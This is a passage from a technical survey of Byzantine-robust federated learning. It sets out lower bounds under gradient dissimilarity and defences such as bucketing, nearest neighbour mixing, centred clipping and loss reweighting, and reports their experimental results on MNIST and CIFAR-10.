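Setting B = 0 gives the uniform bound. In the two-point example, the variance x²/4 equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

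The price is a lower breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error when

δ ≥ 1/(2 + B²)

With B = 0 this is the usual limit of one half. With B² = 2 it is one quarter.

A limiting case of their proof shows why. Suppose three of 12 workers are Byzantine. Three honest workers have the loss ½(x − z)², and the other six have a loss of zero everywhere. The Byzantine workers compute gradients as if their loss were ½x². The honest loss is lowest at x = z.

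If the workers whose loss is lowest at x = z were the Byzantine ones instead, the honest loss would be lowest at x = 0. The server cannot tell which case holds, and z can be arbitrarily far from 0, so the error has no upper bound.

This example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B² = 2. If the three informative honest gradients equal v and the other six are 0, the average is v/3 and the variance is 2v²/9, which is twice the squared average. In general, if f of the n − f honest workers are informative, then B² = (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

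Controlling a quarter of the workers is enough here because six workers provide no information about x, so the attackers only have to match the three that do. The same can happen in a linear model when an input feature appears in only a few workers' data.

Allouah and colleagues' full proof gives the middle group a small curvature, 1/K, instead of zero. When δ is at or above the breakdown point, K can be as large as they like, and the distance between the two minima can grow with it. Below the breakdown point, the condition limits K, so the distance is finite. For strongly convex losses with curvature at least μ, any algorithm then has an excess loss in the worst case of at least

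f · G² / (8μ · (n − (2 + B²)f))

The corresponding lower bound on the squared gradient norm is G²/4 times f/(n − (2 + B²)f). The table gives f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 20 workers.

| Byzantine workers, of 20 | B² = 0 | B² = 2 | B² = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0.50 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

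With few attackers and B = 0, the bound nearly equals Karimireddy and colleagues' bound. With B² = 2, it triples as the number of attackers rises from three to four and becomes infinite at five.

### The matching upper bound

Allouah and colleagues also prove that a good enough aggregation rule can nearly reach this limit. Their proof follows the one for a uniform G, which bounds ‖∇L_H(x)‖² by the rule's squared error plus a term for the drop in the loss. The squared error is now at most κG² + κB²‖∇L_H(x)‖². Moving the part with the gradient to the other side leaves (1 − κB²)‖∇L_H(x)‖² there, which is useful only if κB² < 1. Averaged over T rounds, the squared gradient norm is then at most

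(κG² + 2cD/T) / (1 − κB²)

with the same c and D as in the bound for a uniform G.

When κ has its smallest possible value, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 is the same as δ < 1/(2 + B²), and the error floor is G² times the fraction in the table. The upper and lower bounds on the squared gradient norm then differ by a factor of four. Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that attains this κ exactly. With nearest neighbour mixing, several rules have a κ of the same order, so their error floors are optimal up to a constant, but their breakdown points are below the limit.

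Krum and the medians can fail with a much smaller fraction of Byzantine workers than the general limit. Suppose there are 17 workers. Eight honest workers have the loss ½(x − z)², five honest workers have a loss of zero, and four Byzantine workers always send 0. Nine of the 17 gradients are 0, so Krum, the coordinate median and the geometric median all return 0, and x never moves, however far it is from z. In this example G = 0 and B² = 5/8, so the general limit is 38% Byzantine workers, but these rules fail with 24%. The trimmed mean returns 4/9 of the gradient x − z, so x reaches z. For 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the proven coefficients of Krum and the median guarantee convergence only for B² below about 0.12.

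The factor 1 − κB² also slows training. If κB² = 0.9, the bound requires ten times as many rounds to make the D term equally small. Allouah and colleagues observed slower training under attack but left open whether any algorithm could avoid the slowdown.

Ruan and colleagues tighten the lower bound for rules with a larger κ. For any κ with κB² < 1, they construct a problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule for which the final squared gradient norm is of order κG²/(1 − κB²), so no better guarantee can follow from κ alone. The result doesn't show that Krum or the median does this badly, because they design the rule to make the largest error that κ allows.

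They also simulated such a rule on a one-parameter problem with only honest workers, setting κ to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The final error grew with B², and training worked over a smaller range of B² when κ was larger. Under the condition κB² < 1, the upper limits on B² are 20, 10 and 5.

### What determines B

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues derive both constants from the shape of the losses:

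- G² is twice the mean squared length of the honest gradients at the minimum of L_H.
- B² is 2c_max/μ − 1, where c_max is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss.

G therefore depends only on how much the workers' gradients differ at the minimum. B can be large when the average loss curves much less in one direction than some worker's loss curves in another. If c_max is ten times μ, the formula gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point below 5%.

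However, the formula can overestimate B. In the two-point example, it gives B² = 3 and a breakdown point of 20%, while the true values are 1 and 33%. If all workers have the same loss, the true B is zero, but the formula still gives at least 1. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* instead bounds B² using the similarity of the workers' Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives that describe the curvature of each loss.

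In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) question whether B is large in practice. They study linear regression in which each honest worker i has its own true parameters θᵢ and draws τ new examples in every round. They assume that the inputs on every worker have identity covariance.

Each worker's expected gradient at x is then 2(x − θᵢ). The differences between these gradients don't depend on x, so B is zero for the expected gradients. With finite batches, the differences include a part that grows with x, because the covariance of a worker's τ examples is not exactly the identity. This part shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, apart from logarithmic factors. For any fixed κ, a large enough batch therefore makes κB² small and returns the breakdown point to one half, but the floor due to differences between the θᵢ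 remains.

This result is consistent with the lower bound because its assumption about the inputs excludes the examples used to prove the bound. In the two-point example, one worker's input is always 1 and the other's is always 0, so their covariances differ. Toso and colleagues note that workers can transform their inputs to have an identity covariance if the original covariance is known and invertible, but a covariance of zero is not invertible. If the covariances differ, transforming each worker's inputs separately would also give each worker different coordinates for the shared model.

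Their extension to nonlinear models assumes that all workers have the same input distribution and requires a batch size proportional to the number of parameters. For a large neural network, each worker would need an impractical number of new examples in every round. They leave the more common case, in which workers reuse a fixed dataset, to future work.

Workers can also reduce heterogeneity by changing the loss they train on. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reweights each worker's examples so that all workers train as if they had the same mix of classes. The lower bounds still apply to the reweighted losses, but their constants are smaller if the honest gradients become more alike.

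### Experiments on the limits

Allouah and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on a tenth of MNIST. Ten honest workers each had the images of one digit, and one to nine Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. They tested Krum, the coordinate median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, each after nearest neighbour mixing, for 500 rounds. All four failed consistently once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, which here means four or more attackers.

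Theory that assumes a uniform G puts the breakdown point at one half, so it does not explain failure at a quarter. A value of B² = 2 would explain it, but Allouah and colleagues did not measure B in this experiment. The rules' coefficients may instead be too large for the actual B, as in the example with 17 workers, or the floor due to G may be so high that the model learns little.

Against four attackers, the plain average would still point in the right direction, as with the reversed gradients in the five-attack test, here with 43% of the honest length. The failures therefore show a limit of these four rules more clearly than a limit on every algorithm.

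Allouah and colleagues also compared the two error bounds on MNIST, again with ten honest workers that each had one digit. They estimated the constants at 101 points on a line from the minimum to a distant point where every parameter is 10,000. At each point, they measured the variance of the honest gradients and the size of the average gradient. They used the largest variance as the uniform G². For the other bound, they tried 100 values of B² and chose the pair of G and B that gave the smallest error.

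The bound based on a uniform G was vastly larger than the other one, and the paper calls it vacuous for practical purposes. A uniform G does exist for this model, since its gradients are bounded when the pixel values are. The gap may be smaller in a real run, because training would rarely reach points so far from the minimum. Both estimates also use only a single line in parameter space, so the true constants for the whole space could be larger.

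The regression experiments used the *mg* dataset. Seven honest workers had one data point each, and three Byzantine workers attacked with reversed gradients, inner-product manipulation, the small shift or mimic. The server combined nearest neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean for 40,000 rounds. Training succeeded, although least squares has no uniform G in general. The theory with B covers such problems, so the result supports the weaker assumption, but only on a tiny task.

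Allouah and colleagues compared the theory's prediction with the measured loss for 20 honest workers and 1 to 19 Byzantine ones. The two curves had similar shapes on a logarithmic scale and matched most closely when few workers were Byzantine. When more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the predicted error exceeded the loss at the start of training, so the prediction was useless. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof. They also estimated κ from the rule's largest errors in the same runs, so the comparison tests the form of the bound but not its ability to predict results in advance.

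Ruan and colleagues looked for the error floor in neural networks. They trained a small network on MNIST with 17 workers and compared four robust rules with averaging over the honest workers only. Without attackers, there was a noticeable gap between the robust rules and averaging when the data were strongly non-IID (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1) and the batch size was 64, with or without worker momentum. When the workers had similar data (a parameter of 10) and the batch size was 1, momentum nearly closed the gap.

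The experiments also tested three attacks with 4 of the 17 workers Byzantine, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20. Momentum helped in every case, but a gap remained. This agrees with the theory, in which momentum does not remove the G² part of the floor. The experiments don't show how much of the gap a better aggregation rule could close.

### Models that can fit every worker's data

The lower bounds on the error are proportional to G², so they vanish if G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues propose that over-parameterised models can avoid these bounds in this way, because the honest workers' losses can share a minimum, and (G, B)-dissimilarity can then hold with G = 0.

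As training approaches the minimum, the honest gradients move closer together, and an attacker has less room to hide. The rule's error must shrink with this spread, which is true of any (f, κ)-robust rule. With full gradients, Allouah and colleagues' upper bound then goes to zero if κB² < 1. Karimireddy and colleagues prove the same for mini-batches with worker momentum, if

B² < 1/(60Cδ)

where C is a constant of the aggregation rule.

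The theorem's condition on B² is very strict. The smallest C that follows from the proofs is 16 for the geometric median and about 85 for Krum, in both cases after the server averages gradients in random groups. With 10% Byzantine workers, B² must then be below about 0.01 for the geometric median and 0.002 for Krum. At that fraction, the general breakdown point rules out a guarantee only when B² is 8 or more, so convergence might be possible over a wide range of B² that the theorem does not cover.

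Even when G = 0, the error can be unbounded, as it was in the example with 12 workers because B² was 2. An aggregation rule can tolerate a Byzantine fraction δ only if the squared length of the average honest gradient is more than δ/(1 − δ) times the mean squared length of the individual honest gradients. With 10% Byzantine workers, the average honest gradient must be longer than a third of the root-mean-square length of the individual ones, and with 20%, longer than half.

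Workers with unrelated data may not meet this requirement. If h honest gradients have the same length and are all perpendicular to each other, their variance is h − 1 times the squared length of their average. With B² = h − 1, a single attacker among the h + 1 workers already reaches the breakdown point. Even a model that can fit all the data may therefore have no guarantee during training.

Karimireddy and colleagues offer some evidence that wider networks have a smaller B. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on label-sorted MNIST with 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine. The wider networks reached a lower training loss and had a smaller B². However, MNIST is easy to fit, and B² may not keep falling to the small values that the theorem requires.

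The assumption G = 0 is also less plausible when workers' data conflict. If two hospitals give the same scan different diagnoses, no model of any size can fit both labels. Language data have a similar problem, because the same words can have many continuations, whose frequencies can differ between workers. A very large model might avoid some of these conflicts by memorising longer texts, but not those between identical inputs.

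Karimireddy and colleagues note that, over a large but bounded range of parameters, B² can be made smaller by making G² larger. This can make the condition on B easier to satisfy, but it also brings back the error floor, which only a shared minimum can remove.

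## Methods that bring honest gradients closer together before aggregation

The error bounds of Krum and the coordinate median are proportional to the variance of the honest vectors. The server can reduce this variance by averaging some of the vectors together before it applies either rule. The workers' data still differ as much as before, so the lower bounds on error still hold, but both rules can come much closer to them.

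### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a simple version called bucketing. Each round, the server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and passes the n/s averages to Krum, the median or another rule.

Averaging s honest vectors divides their variance by about s, but a single Byzantine vector is enough to spoil a group. Suppose there are twelve workers, two of them Byzantine, and each of the ten honest workers has images of a different digit. For the bias gradients at the start of training, the group size has these effects:

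| Group size s | Vectors passed to the rule | Mean squared distance of honest groups from the honest average | Largest Byzantine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.90 | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 3 | 4 | 0.23 | 2 of 4 (50%) |

With groups of size s = 3, the two attackers can corrupt half of the groups, so no aggregation rule can give a guarantee. The group size must therefore stay below n/(2f).

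Averaging gradients in groups before aggregation is worthwhile when attackers are rare. If the server chooses the group size s in inverse proportion to δ, the fraction of Byzantine workers, the Byzantine share of the groups stays fixed while the honest variance falls in proportion to δ. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the errors of Krum and the medians then also fall in proportion to δ, which is the best possible order, provided that fewer than a quarter of the groups are Byzantine for Krum and fewer than half for the medians. With no attackers, the server can put all the workers in one group and take the plain average.

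They repeated their attacker-free test on long-tailed MNIST and their mimic test, this time with s = 2. The table shows each rule's accuracy with bucketing and its gain over the same rule without bucketing.

| Rule | No attackers | Gain (points) | Mimic attack | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.74% | 0.0 | 92.67% | −0.1 |
| Krum | 93.27% | 3.4 | 53.15% | 15.8 |
| Coordinate median | 95.59% | 15.2 | 78.60% | 14.3 |
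| Geometric median | 97.34% | 14.7 | 91.17% | 12.2 |

In the first test, a network that recognises only the four most common digits would score about 94%, so bucketing let the networks learn about four or five digits instead of two or three. The median improved because it ignores a digit that appears in fewer than half of its inputs. Without bucketing, half of the workers must have the digit. When bucketing averages workers in pairs, about 29% of the workers are enough to put the digit in half of the pairs. The pairs also change every round, so a slightly rarer digit sometimes appears in half of them.

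Krum still performed poorly under the mimic attack. With 25 workers and s = 2 there are 13 groups, and the five attackers can corrupt five of them, or 38%, well above the quarter that the proof covers. However, in the label-flipping test, where plain Krum selected Byzantine workers almost every time, bucketing spread its selections more evenly over the workers as s grew.

In a test with 53 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, larger groups sped up training only a little more, and Karimireddy and colleagues judged a group size of s = 2 good enough. That size still worked when they raised the Byzantine fraction to nearly 25%.

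Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over the random choice of groups. If every pair happens to contain two workers with the same digit, the group averages differ as much as the original vectors did. They argue that such rounds give attackers their best opportunities.

### Nearest neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose a deterministic alternative called nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself, and then applies Krum, the median or another rule to the n mixed vectors.

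In the earlier example with 17 workers, eight honest workers had their optimum at 1, five had theirs at 0, and four attackers copied those five. With Krum or the median, training ended at 0, although the honest optimum is 8/13, or about 0.62.

Mixing replaces each gradient with the average of 13 vectors. A worker in the first group averages eight copies of x − 1 and five of x to get x − 8/13. A worker in the second group averages nine copies of x and four of x − 1 to get x − 4/13. Nine of the 17 mixed vectors equal x − 4/13, so Krum and the median return that value and training ends at about 0.31. This halves the error, so the squared error falls from 1.6 to 0.4 times the honest variance.

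Mixing also helps in the example where Krum and the medians never moved x because nine of the 17 gradients were zero. Each mixed vector contains at least 4/13 of the non-zero gradient, so x reaches its optimum.

### The proof for mixing

If a rule is (f, κ)-robust on its own, Allouah and colleagues prove that with mixing its coefficient is at most

κ′ = 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

The proof has three steps. As before, S is the set of honest workers and V is the variance of their vectors.

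1. Take any point μ and average the n − f vectors nearest to it. These vectors and the members of S each make up n − f of the n vectors, so each set has at most f members that the other lacks. Only these vectors, at most 2f in total, make the two averages differ. The vectors nearest to μ also have a total squared distance to μ no larger than that of S. The squared distance between the two averages is therefore at most 4f/(n − f) times the mean squared distance from the members of S to μ.
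2. Let μ be each honest vector in turn. The mean squared distance between two honest vectors is 2V, so the mixed honest vectors lie at a mean squared distance of at most 8f/(n − f) · V from the honest average. This total includes their remaining variance and any shift in their average.
3. The rule's squared error relative to the average of the mixed honest vectors is at most κ times their remaining variance. Combining this error with the shift gives the factor κ + 1.

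This bound goes to zero as attackers become rare, but it improves on the rule alone only when they are already fairly rare:

| Workers n, attackers f | Krum | Krum with mixing | Coordinate median | Median with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1 | 6.1 | 0.57 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 17, 1 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 100, 10 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 17, 4 | 8.7 | 24 | 8.3 | 23 |

In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give δ < κ/(8 + 9κ) as the condition for an improvement. The right-hand side is below 1/9 for every κ, so the bound never improves when more than about 11% of workers are Byzantine. For Krum the threshold is slightly under 10%.

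### Mixing in practice

Allouah and colleagues repeated their five-attack MNIST test with bucketing and with mixing. With 17 workers and 4 attackers, where the bound for Krum rises from 8.7 to 24, mixing greatly improved accuracy. The table shows each combination's accuracy under its most damaging attack.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
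| Coordinate median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |

The bound and the results differ because the bound covers the worst possible inputs. For 17 workers and 4 attackers, step 2 of the proof allows mixing to increase the squared distance from the honest average by a factor of 2.5. In the example with eight, five and four workers, mixing reduced that squared distance by 85%.

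The trimmed mean shows the same discrepancy. Its coefficient already has the best possible order without mixing. Mixing raises the bound from 3.9 to about 12, but it also raised worst-case accuracy by more than 50 points. Allouah and colleagues suggest that analyzing average rather than worst-case inputs could explain this.

Bucketing lowered the worst-case accuracy of the geometric median. Grouping 17 workers in pairs gives nine groups, and four attackers can corrupt four of them, or 44%. Under the small-shift attack, the geometric median's accuracy was 92% without bucketing and 40% with it. With bucketing, the median and trimmed mean have identical results because removing the four highest and four lowest of nine values leaves only the median.

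Mixing did not give the highest accuracy under every attack either. It lowered the geometric median's accuracy under the small shift from 92% to 81%, and under three other attacks the geometric median was less accurate with mixing than with bucketing. The advantage of mixing is that all four rules kept at least 70% accuracy under every attack.

On CIFAR-10 with 2 of 17 workers Byzantine, the small-shift attack kept the bucketed coordinate median at about 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, even when the workers' data were similar. The bucketed geometric median barely reached 30% in that case, while the mixed rules did much better. Allouah and colleagues also measured each method's error relative to the honest spread at every training step and found it smaller and steadier with mixing than with bucketing.

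Mixing needs a reliable upper bound on f. If the server assumes f̂ attackers but f is larger, each average covers more vectors (n − f̂) than there are honest ones (n − f). Every mixed vector then includes at least one Byzantine vector, however distant, so a single extreme value can corrupt all the inputs to the aggregation rule.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping limits how far each vector can pull the result, so the server does not have to select a vector or a middle value. The server starts from a reference point v, such as the previous round's output, and computes

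F = v + (1/n) · sum of (Vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Vᵢ − v‖)

The server leaves a vector unchanged if it is within distance τ of v. If a vector is farther away, the server shortens its difference from v to length τ. The f Byzantine workers can therefore move the result by at most δτ from where it would be if they had all sent v.

Suppose ten honest workers each hold a different digit and three attackers send the same very large vector. With v = 0 and τ = 0.95, the server leaves every honest bias gradient unchanged, because each has a length just below 0.95. The honest gradients cancel, and the attackers' vectors, clipped to length 0.95, shift the result by 3/13 of 0.95, or 0.22. In the same setting, the attackers could shift plain Krum's result by 0.87.

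The result depends on the radius. If the radius were ten times larger, the attackers could shift the result by 2.2, more than twice the length of an honest gradient. An infinite radius gives the plain average. If the radius is so small that the server shortens every vector to the same length, a worker with a large gradient counts no more than one with a small gradient.

The result also depends on v. If v is far from the honest vectors, one step moves it towards them by at most τ. An attack that lasts for many rounds can also shift v. If the server reuses its previous output as v and the honest gradients stay the same, the shift in the example grows from 0.22 to about 0.3.

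Karimireddy and colleagues got their best results with this rule. With bucketing, it reached 98.75% accuracy without attackers and 92.56% under the mimic attack. Plain averaging also did well in both tests, so these tests do not show how much protection the radius gave.

They set the clipping radius τ to 10/(1 − β) in every experiment, where β is the momentum weight. The radius has to grow with β because they used PyTorch, which adds up past gradients without multiplying new ones by 1 − β and so produces longer vectors. This radius worked at β = 0.9 but failed at β = 0.99 under label flipping. They leave how to make the radius adjust itself as an open problem. They recommend centred clipping for practical use, and the geometric median with bucketing and worker momentum where a good radius is hard to find.

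Wang and colleagues prove that repeated clipping steps are equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance for vectors inside the radius and in proportion to the distance outside it. With the ideal radius, they obtain the coefficient

κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

which is about 6.2 for 17 workers and 4 attackers, and 0.05 for 100 workers and one attacker. The ideal radius depends on the honest average and variance, which the server does not know.

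They also show that clipping leaves an error even if v is the exact honest average. If the honest vectors all lie at distance G from their average, the ideal clipping radius is G · √((1 − δ)/δ). If all attackers then send distant vectors in the same direction, they move the result by √(δ(1 − δ)) · G in the first step, which is 0.42G for 4 attackers among 17 workers.

### What the server must compute and know

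| Method | Extra work for the server | What the server must choose | Byzantine fraction that the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | One pass over the vectors | Group size s | Below 1/(4s) for Krum and 1/(2s) for the medians |
| Nearest neighbour mixing | Distances between all pairs of vectors | f | Below 1/2 |
| Centred clipping | One pass over the vectors per step | Radius τ and reference point v | Up to 10% for one step, below 1/2 with the ideal radius |

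Bucketing can save time overall, because Krum compares only a quarter as many pairs when s = 2. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum and more than the coordinate median.

None of the three methods needs clean data or any change to what honest workers send, though all three work better when workers send momentum.

### Reweighting each worker's loss

Erbani and colleagues reduce the spread before the workers send their gradients, unlike bucketing and mixing, which act afterward. Each worker multiplies the loss of every example by q/p, where p is the share of that example's class in the worker's own data and q is a target share that all workers use.

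For example, suppose a worker's images are one sixth dogs, one sixth flowers and four sixths frogs, and the target is one third each. Dog and flower images get a weight of 2, and frog images get a weight of ½. The worker's gradient is then close to the one it would compute from an even mix.

The method assumes that workers differ only in their class shares, so the examples of a given class follow the same distribution on every worker. This assumption fails, for example, when hospitals use different scanners. When it holds, Erbani and colleagues prove that the honest gradients converge to the same vector as the datasets grow, so G² goes to zero.

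Each worker also needs some examples of every class. If a worker has only threes, every image gets a weight of 0.1, which makes the worker's gradient ten times shorter but doesn't change its direction. With one digit per worker, all honest gradients shrink by the same factor, so the differences between them stay the same relative to their length.

The workers must agree on the target shares, which can come from public statistics, a decision about which classes matter, or the workers' own reports. Byzantine workers can falsify their reports, and Erbani and colleagues also tested this attack.

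The table shows their MNIST results for a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. Each number is the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the training run, five attacks and four rules (the coordinate median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Multi-Krum).

| Byzantine workers | Rules alone | Mixing | Weighted loss | Weighted loss and mixing | Both, with false class reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
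| 2 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 6 | 58.8 | 67.5 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| 8 | 17.3 | 35.2 | 54.5 | 64.6 | 48.7 |

The weighted loss made little difference with two attackers, but with six it raised accuracy by more than 20 points compared with mixing. False reports did little harm until there were eight attackers.

On Purchase100, which has 100 classes, adding the weighted loss to mixing lowered accuracy when there were few attackers. With two attackers and the same Dirichlet parameter, mixing alone reached 69.6%, compared with 64.0% for both methods together. With six attackers, mixing alone reached 28.9% and both methods together reached 52.6%. A likely reason for the drop with few attackers is that many workers have few or no examples of some classes. Rare examples then receive very large weights, which adds noise, and missing classes cannot be reweighted.

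These experiments assign images to workers by class, which matches the method's assumption exactly. They do not test data in which the same class looks different on different workers.

### Ignoring distant vectors completely

Wang and colleagues try to remove the error that distant vectors cause under clipping. They replace the Huber loss with a truncated-quadratic loss, which is constant outside the radius. In each step, the server ignores the vectors outside the radius and moves v by the sum of Vᵢ − v over the others, divided by n.

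They prove the same coefficient for this rule as for clipping. It is no smaller probably because an attacker's vector just inside the radius still counts in full, although a distant one now has no effect. If all f attackers send a vector just inside the radius, they move the result by almost δτ, as they could under clipping.

Their experiments agree with this calculation. They trained a network on MNIST with 20 workers, sorting a fraction ρ of the data by label and spreading the rest at random. The table gives the lowest accuracy across six attacks when 6 of the 20 workers were Byzantine. The Huber row is the rule equivalent to centred clipping, and Krum is the variant that leaves out f vectors.

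| Rule | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated quadratic | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Coordinate median | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Huber | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

In each column, the new rule was least accurate under the small-shift attack, whose vectors stay close to the honest ones. The Huber rule did slightly better under that attack at all three values of ρ, but it failed completely when attackers reversed their gradients. Centred clipping, by contrast, did well in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, though the two studies used different radius settings and differed in other ways.

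The rules in the table ran without mixing. In a separate test with 6 Byzantine workers and long attack vectors, mixing improved several of the older rules up to ρ = 0.6, but those rules failed when ρ was above 0.8. The new rule did better than all of them at every ρ.

The server has to estimate the radius from the received vectors. Wang and colleagues estimate the honest average with the coordinate median, and the spread in each coordinate with the median distance of the values from that median. On MNIST, these estimates worked about as well as the true average and spread.

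The estimate could fail on more extreme data. With one digit per worker, nine of the ten honest values in each bias are 0.1 and one is −0.9. The median distance from the median is zero, so the server would estimate no spread, although the true variance is 0.9. The radius could then become so small that the server ignores the only worker with a given digit.

### Keeping the momentum of absent workers

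In large federated systems, only some workers take part in each round, and attackers can be a majority of them. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2026) tests a setting with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, where each worker takes part in a round with probability p = 0.1. A typical round has only two or three workers. Attackers outnumber honest workers in about 7% of rounds, and no aggregation rule can help in those rounds.

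The server keeps each worker's latest momentum and applies the robust rule to all n vectors, new and old, so the Byzantine share is always 20%. Before reusing an old vector, the server shrinks it slightly for each round the worker missed, so that random participation doesn't add noise proportional to the vector's length.

This method does not make the honest gradients more alike. It keeps every honest worker's data represented in every round, and the error floor remains proportional to δG² however few workers take part. Its proof assumes (G, B)-dissimilarity and a limit on the Byzantine fraction,

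δ < 1/(60c(B² + α(1 − p)))

where c is a constant of the aggregation rule and α is the weight of a new gradient in the momentum. With c = 10, B = 0 and α = 1, the limit at p = 0.1 is below 0.2%, which would not allow even one attacker among 25 workers. A smaller α loosens the limit when B = 0, but the experiments went far beyond the case that the proof covers most directly.

The tests used a small network on MNIST with p = 0.5 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1. With centred clipping as the robust rule, the new method had the highest final accuracy in most combinations of data and attack. On CIFAR-10, two standard methods that aggregate only the participating workers' vectors collapsed in the first pass through the data. Results were similar with Krum and the two medians, but the new method did poorly with some of these rules. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* attributes those failures to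 a combination of participation rate and Byzantine fraction that the rule cannot tolerate.

The server also needs memory for one vector per worker. At four bytes per number, this is about 1.1 gigabytes for 25 workers and ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, and would be 4 terabytes for 1,000 workers and a billion parameters.
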